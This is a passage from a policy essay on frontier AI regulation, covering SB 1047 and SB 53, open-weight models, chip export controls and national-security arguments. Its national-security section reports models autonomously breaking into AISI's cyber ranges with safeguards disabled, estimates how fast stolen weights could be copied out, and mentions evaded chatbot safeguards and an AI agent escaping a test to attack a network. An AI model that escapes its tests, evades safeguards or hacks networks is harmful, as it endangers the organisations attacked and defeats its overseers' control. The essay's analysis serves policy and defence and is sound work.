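The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 was partly about who is responsible for modified copies of a model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gave the original developer duties for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or similarly grave harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

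Responsibility passed to another company only if that company fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. At the prices used in earlier examples, that much computing costs $21 million to $42 million. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third rule.

Supporters could argue that the original developer is best placed to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. Critics answered that no developer can foresee what strangers will do with its model, so the safest way to comply would be not to publish it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that August that the bill would hurt open-source development and academic research. Governor Newsom later chose her to co-lead the group that wrote the California Report.

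The bill's duty of reasonable care was a greater obstacle to publishing a model's weights than its shutdown duty, which many critics feared most. After a disaster, a court would have decided whether publishing the weights had been careless, and few companies could have predicted the decision. The shutdown duty in the final text covered only the copies a developer controlled.

The bill also handled cheap modifications badly. It counted a fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed with $200 of computing. The state could still have argued that the original model "materially enabled" any harm such a copy caused, and the developer's testing plan had to cover the removal of safeguards.

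In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The veto therefore left the argument about open weights unresolved.

### What SB 53 dropped

SB 53 avoids the argument over open models because it has no duty of care for other people's copies of a model, no ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. It also leaves out SB 1047's requirement that operators of large computing clusters identify customers who could be training a covered model. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

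SB 53 also has smaller penalties than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later one. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. An open-weight developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing the required documents and reporting incidents it discovers. But California gave up most of its power over a release that the developer has honestly described as dangerous.

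### Where Europe's exemption ends

A provider qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption from technical documentation only if it publishes the model's weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences limited to research or non-commercial use. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the weights don't show what data the model was trained on.

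The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights can replace some documentation but not a risk assessment. The Act's preamble adds that compliance is harder to secure after an open release, so early notification is especially important for open models.

In practice, the exemption may extend to some very capable models. A table published by Epoch AI estimates the training compute of several leading open-weight models:

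| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% |

Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, close to GPT-5's 150, although GPT-5 may have used about 11 times as much compute. The compute estimates may leave out synthetic data and some reinforcement learning, which the EU counts, so the official totals could be higher. If the estimates are roughly right, the Commission would have to designate such models individually, and none comes near California's threshold.

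### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher increased the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

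Four months is probably a low estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and that developers of closed models sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that outside hosting services may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

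AISI measured hacking skills separately. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a newer result from October.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
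| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI summarises its findings as a lag of 4 to 7 months for open models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns against applying the figure to other capabilities, such as biology. The figure also can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its task results because it had fewer networks than tasks.

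### What the lag buys

Suppose a closed American model gains a dangerous hacking skill on 1 January, and the law makes its developer limit that skill to vetted users. If open models lag closed ones by four months, anyone will be able to download a similar model by about 1 May, and if the lag is seven months, by about 1 August. A rule that binds only closed developers in one country therefore gives defenders roughly that long to fix software. The danger after that is real. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, on users who had not yet received the fixes.

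The rule could change the lag between closed and open models. If a government review delayed closed releases by two months and open developers kept their pace, a four-month lag would shrink to two. But if open developers rely on training their models on closed models' answers, known as distillation, the review would slow them too. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, so it excludes any time the developer spent using the model internally. If the developer used it for six weeks before release, a four-month lag would give it about five and a half months with the model before open rivals caught up.

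Restricting American open-weight models would achieve less if comparable Chinese models remained available. If an American developer matched the closed frontier but had to wait six months before publishing the weights, a Chinese model with a four-month lag would appear two months earlier. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. In the week to 3 December, Chinese laboratories produced 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, and American ones produced 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. OpenRouter is one platform popular with developers, and American models still dominate broader measures of use.

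More than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature limits on open weights by early August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because required testing before publication takes weeks and does not affect most releases, whereas a long compulsory wait mainly gives the market to foreign developers.

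US export policy has so far mostly not restricted published model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule controlled certain closed weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

### University computing

Almost no university could train a model that the frontier laws cover. A research group with eight H100 chips, running for a month at the effective speed used earlier, performs:

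8 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 8.3 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 1/1,200 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/12,000 of California's. Princeton University announced a much larger cluster of 300 H100 chips in 2024. If it ran only one project, that cluster would need about two years and eight months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and 26 years to reach California's 10^26.

The same cluster would pass the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, in under ten days. However, the AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that published such a model for anyone to use might lose that exemption, but if it used an open licence, it would still not have to produce the technical documentation.

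### Studying models that others built

Restrictions affect academics mostly through the models they study. An article in Just Security argues that most universities will never be able to build frontier models from scratch and will work with open ones instead. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 235 gigabytes, which just fits on three H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Fine-tuning every parameter usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 47 H100s, though some methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added weights.

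A researcher with a model's weights can examine the calculations behind an answer or measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore dangerous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Someone who can only send requests to a closed model needs special tools from the developer to do either. AISI says some of its own safety research needs weights. A model six months behind the frontier is usually good enough for research on how language models work in general, but it is much less useful for studying whether the newest model hides its intentions.

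Developers can also stop releasing open models for commercial reasons. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but withheld those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. No American law required the change. Amazon, meanwhile, has published its first open-weight model. Anyone who blames regulation for a loss of open models would need to separate its effect from that of company decisions like these.

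Restrictions on foreign researchers can do more direct harm. The June order to Anthropic, as the company described it, made no exception for foreign academics. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. A foreign student who lost access to Fable 5 could still download a Chinese model, so such an order may push American laboratories towards Chinese models, which Washington trusts least.

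Secrecy about methods began well before these laws. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method in March 2023, citing competition and safety, and such secrecy is now normal among closed developers. If regulation required developers to guard training methods as closely as weights, their researchers would publish even less. Disclosure rules make companies reveal more, but the documents they file rarely contain enough detail for a scientist to repeat the work.

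### Exemptions, access and public computing

A research exemption is easy to grant, and Europe already has one. It protects academics who train their own models, but few train models large enough for the restrictions to matter, and it doesn't help those who need someone else's model. Exempting published weights based on who produced them would also be risky, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a university releases it.

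Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith. This would help researchers who fear a lawsuit or losing their account after finding a way around a chatbot's safeguards. Safe harbours would not give researchers a model's weights, but a developer could let approved scientists work with the weights on its own secure computers, much as the proposed biosecurity rules would do with dangerous data.

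METR's investigation at OpenAI is partial evidence that such access works, because no outsider could have reconstructed the agents' attack from the finished model. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. A legal right of access would need to take that choice away from the developer, at least for serious incidents.

Public computing would let academics do more with the open models they already have. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for researchers and start-ups, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The idea comes from SB 1047, which made the cluster conditional on the legislature funding it.

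A thousand H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 million a year and perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly enough for one training run at the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If 100 research groups shared them equally, each would get 1.3 × 10^23 operations a year, 15 times what a group with eight chips can do in a month. That would be enough for serious experiments on open-weight models, but not for training an academic rival to GPT-6 Astra. If more groups apply than the cluster can serve, California could choose among the good proposals by lottery and later compare what the selected and rejected groups published.

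## What is the national security case for control?

Officials who restrict open models or foreign researchers usually cite national security. The term covers several separate dangers, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Criminals or hostile states might use a model to attack people, a spy might steal it, or a rival country might gain a military or economic lead by building a better one.

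### How well can the newest models hack?

The best public evidence on misuse comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range described earlier, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the same range in six of ten attempts, and a second range that no model had finished before in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck.

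Neither range had any defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. The designers did not deliberately add any weaknesses. The model has to take administrative control of the research network.

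AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which is probably the fastest run.

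The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could improve them. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but they could do worse against a company with a competent security team.

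Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, also cautioned that the results did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

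Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of such warnings pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it does little to show that these models' hacking ability is harmless.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory have also increased. The NCSC received more in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and one major attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the increase may be because victims have become better at recognising AI's role, and the count does not show how many attackers needed a frontier model. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their aims much (*The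 impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

Limits on access to AI hacking skills will not last long. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months, which would mean between January and March given Astra's September release. He advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, which would help against any attacker.

### What did the laboratory trial find?

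The evidence on biological weapons points to a smaller effect, but it is older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76). The chatbots were frontier models of mid-2025 without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

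Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with chatbots reached more of the intermediate stages, though, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a moderate gain or a slight loss. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

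Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if chatbots doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a rough calculation shows that a trial of this size would find no significant difference more than half the time. The trial also tested only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

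Computer-based studies have found very different results. In one from 2026, novices with models answered biosecurity-related questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. Newer models probably don't explain the difference in results, because that study used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which also date from 2025, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The models helped much more with knowing what to do than with doing it by hand.

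Hong and colleagues' trial can't show how much later models would help the same people. The chatbots in the trial often recommended the wrong materials, and a model that stopped making such mistakes might help much more. No laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have reported results. Reflection, an AI developer, says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its own laboratory trial is at an early stage. It did compare how well novices could plan with its Beam model and with Kimi K3, but only on paper, and the difference was not statistically significant.

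A government should therefore not claim that chatbots already enable novices to make biological weapons. It also can't rely on a trial of 2025 models to decide that 2027 models need no testing. Repeating the trial every year with new models and more participants would cost little compared with training one of those models.

### How well do developers guard their weights?

A foreign government that steals a model's weights gets much of the benefit of a training run it did not pay for. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so theft is especially useful to a country short of chips.

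RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
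| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. The present level is harder to establish because developers seldom publish independent assessments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its security against most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or states. By that description, its security was above SL2 but below SL3, which also requires stopping disloyal insiders. In August 2026, the European Commission asked developers about theft, but it has not published their answers.

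AI may also make each security level harder to maintain. RAND's SL2 attacker has up to $10,000, enough for 59 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at AISI's median cost. An AI laboratory is presumably better guarded than Zero Energy, and the public version of the model has safeguards. But once similar skills are available without safeguards, a lone hacker may be able to carry out attacks that used to take a team.

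Some defences are simple. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of a billion bits per second, copying them takes:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to ten million bits per second, copying the weights out over the network takes more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun using limits of this kind. These limits do little to stop an employee who can carry out a disk, so a developer also has to restrict who can access the weights.

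Belfield expects companies aiming for SL4 or SL5 to need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies. A legal duty to reach those levels would therefore have to come with government help, which would involve the state much more closely in the companies' work.

### Knowing, using and denying

A government may want to know about a model before anyone else, so that it can repair its own systems or judge what a rival could build. It may want to use the model, for instance to analyse intelligence, find weaknesses in software or plan operations. Or it may want to deny the model to an enemy, which is one purpose of chip controls. Evidence that models can hack shows that all three would be useful, but not that a lead of a few months would give a country lasting military dominance.

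The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it permit every lawful use. Officials argued that the law already governs surveillance and weapons, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, arguing that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that current models were too unreliable for such weapons.

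The government threatened to label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and also to compel the company's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods. These threats seem hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the product is too dangerous to buy and the second that it is essential. The government carried out the first threat, and early rulings in Anthropic's lawsuits were mixed. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

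The Pentagon was right that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. But existing law may permit kinds of surveillance that legislators never considered, because nobody could read so much data when they wrote it. Congress could write limits on that surveillance into law. A company's refusal is a weak substitute because the government can go to a competitor, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

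### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known attempt to base AI policy on rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep chips, model weights and dangerous skills away from terrorists, and to strengthen their economies and armed forces, for example by making more chips at home.

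The most disputed idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened state would spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Because every state can foresee this, none should try to race ahead alone. The paper also opposes a secret crash programme, because rivals would discover and attack it.

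Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, while the danger is still only predicted. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the related objection in the magazine *AI Frontiers* that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance.

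Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone names it, so it is better for them to agree on warning signs and inspections in advance. That is a good argument for inspections, but not for relying on the threat of sabotage. Outsiders cannot currently estimate the training compute of the newest closed models. Even if intelligence agencies can make better estimates, a government that sabotaged a competitor's project would risk war over a disputed assessment of its research.

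### A government or allied project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Belfield proposed a joint project by the United States, its allies and private companies. The partners would agree on a pilot, invest more if it went well, gradually add the remaining frontier projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips.

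Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than one run by a large technology company or a single country. The security argument is plausible, because guarding one set of facilities to SL5 should be easier than guarding those of five companies. But a thief or saboteur would need to get into only one project, and there would be no competitor to expose a mistake in its safety methods. China would also be unlikely to see an American-led alliance to build the strongest AI as peaceful. A small pilot on secure training would test some of the benefits without giving one institution a monopoly.

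### The security case against tight control

Opponents of control say that delay at home gives the lead to a rival. This is a serious objection to a cap on training that only one country adopts, but a much weaker one to a review before release. Barnett agrees that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. If the government reviews every model for 60 days while research continues, each model reaches customers 60 days late, but the delays do not accumulate and the laboratory's own lead does not shrink. The armed forces could use a model during its review. The developer would lose some revenue, which could slow its next model, though probably not by much.

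Defenders also need the tools that attackers use. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for weaknesses. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. If the law had reserved such models for the armed forces, AISI's engineers might have missed that flaw. Governments can reply that developers should give vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic did when it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software with Mythos Preview. But such vetting favours large, well-known organisations. Access has to expand quickly because smaller organisations, such as local hospitals, are unlikely to be included at first.

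Secrecy makes errors harder to find. AISI published the configuration mistake in its own test, so anyone can take it into account when judging the result. If the test had been classified, ministers might have heard only that the models succeeded every time. Officials have good reasons to withhold details of an actual attack method, and evaluators with security clearances can check those details. But these evaluators are a poor replacement for public criticism, because they usually need the government's permission to disagree with it in public.

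A government with exclusive access to a powerful model could use it against its own citizens or political opponents. The concern is practical, since surveillance was one of the two uses at issue in the Pentagon dispute, though officials denied wanting to break the law. Supporters of state access answer that private control is no more democratic and that courts and legislatures can supervise an agency. Such supervision works only if someone keeps records of what the agency asks the model to do and an outside body can read them, so a law that gives the state special access should require both.

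### Talks with China

The usual answer to the fear of falling behind is for rival countries to slow down together. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

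An incident channel could be useful even if the American and Chinese governments agree on nothing else. If an AI agent escapes from an American test and attacks a Chinese network, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack by the US government. Limits on training are much more demanding, because each side would need to verify the other's compliance. Barnett points out that military data centres may hold AI chips that neither army wants inspectors to see. He also argues that verification should begin before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, since no state could later prove that it had deleted every copy.

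Other governments want a wider agreement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to ITPro, he wants humans to stay in control of AI systems, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage risks. Those commitments would be easier to agree on than a cap on training, but they would do little to reassure a government that fears its rival is cheating.

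### Where the recommendations conflict

| Argument | What it recommends | What this can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests before release and limits on who can use dangerous skills | Defence by organisations without access |
| Theft | Strong security from the point in training when the weights are worth stealing | Speed of research and access for outside scientists |
| Rivalry: knowing | Confidential reports and early government testing | Public scrutiny |
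| Rivalry: using | Fast development at home and military access | Security, safety testing and civil liberties |
| Rivalry: denying | Restrictions on exports and open weights | Allies' access and foreign researchers |

A politician who cites "national security" for all of these at once is asking developers to move quickly but carefully, and to share their models with the army but almost no one else. Legislators should ask which danger a proposed rule addresses. The June 2026 directive, for instance, denied foreigners access to Anthropic's models, although the reported problem was a safeguard that anyone, foreign or not, could have evaded.

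The argument for preventing theft conflicts least with the other national security arguments. Securing a model makes it harder for criminals to misuse and for rivals to copy, and developers can start without first deciding how dangerous the model will be. Even people who mainly want speed should accept some delay for security, because a developer with a four-month lead on a new capability can lose that lead in the 2.2 hours it takes to copy the weights.

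Limits on access are justified for particular skills, especially hacking, where the evidence is now strong. These limits should be temporary, and defenders should have access from the start. For biology, the case for testing is stronger than the case for broad limits on ordinary users, at least until someone repeats the laboratory trial with current models. The argument for racing has the least direct evidence because it depends on how large and lasting the winner's advantage would be, which nobody has measured.

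## Do controls on chip exports achieve their security aims?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. Its officials want to slow the training of Chinese frontier models, limit what China's armed forces can do with AI, and keep a large American lead in total computing power. Politicians often treat these aims as one. When the government tightened the controls in November 2026, the chairman of a House committee on China said the change would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But the controls could preserve the lead without keeping many chips from the Chinese army, so each aim should be assessed separately.

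### Few suppliers and countable goods

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia and AMD design most of those on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest patterns on the silicon, and it has never delivered one to China. US export controls cover much of this supply chain because the "foreign direct product rule" applies them to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

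Chips are also physical goods, so sellers can count them and customs officers can inspect them. Control gets harder after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip, detect its diversion through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent chips or combining weaker ones. The rules provide no way to do any of this.

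### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wrote the October 2022 rule. It restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise similar to its best products. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test to one based mainly on "total processing performance", or TPP. This is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

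989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main limit was 4,800, so Nvidia designed yet another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip factories and packaging companies to make. TSMC had unknowingly produced processors for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, on orders placed by another company. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors.

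The Biden administration's broadest measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, also issued in January 2025. It would have required licences worldwide, with easier access for countries and companies that accepted security conditions, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

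The Trump administration tightened the controls in April 2025 by requiring licences for the H20, then relaxed them in July by promising to grant those licences (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). In December it relaxed them again by agreeing to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the same top speed as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20.

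### Licences for 880,000 chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set terms for selling some advanced chips to China. Under the policy, the Bureau considers applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders and that the Chinese buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

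Sales of a product to China also can't exceed half the number of units shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The cap applies to each product separately, so it does not limit how much computing power China acquires in total.

Records released by a House committee in November showed what BIS had done with this discretion. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Tencent's share was 150,000, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. At the effective speed used in earlier examples, those chips could repeat the training run of Grok 4, the largest publicly known, in:

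5 × 10^26 ÷ (150,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds, or 96 days

None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to Lau and colleagues. What happened afterwards is less clear. Nvidia said "we have since stopped shipping H200s to China", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, which could mean that some had shipped. China's government contributed to the delay. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to bring H200s into the country.

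### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that can't buy advanced AI chips may still be able to rent them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The 2023 rule prohibited exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims that the rule covered renting all along, which surprised many of the companies involved.

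An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removes the doubt for large rentals. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already rented out more than this have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

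Seven hundred and fifty chips are more useful than they sound. In a year they could perform:

750 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models of early 2026. The rule therefore stops developers from renting clusters for frontier-scale training, but a patient developer could still rent enough compute to train a strong model. Chips at several sites count together if the sites share work, so a developer could not easily combine small clusters for one training run, though it might still use separate clusters to serve customers.

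The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company, in which case the exporter has to file monthly reports.

### Blacklisting one company at a time

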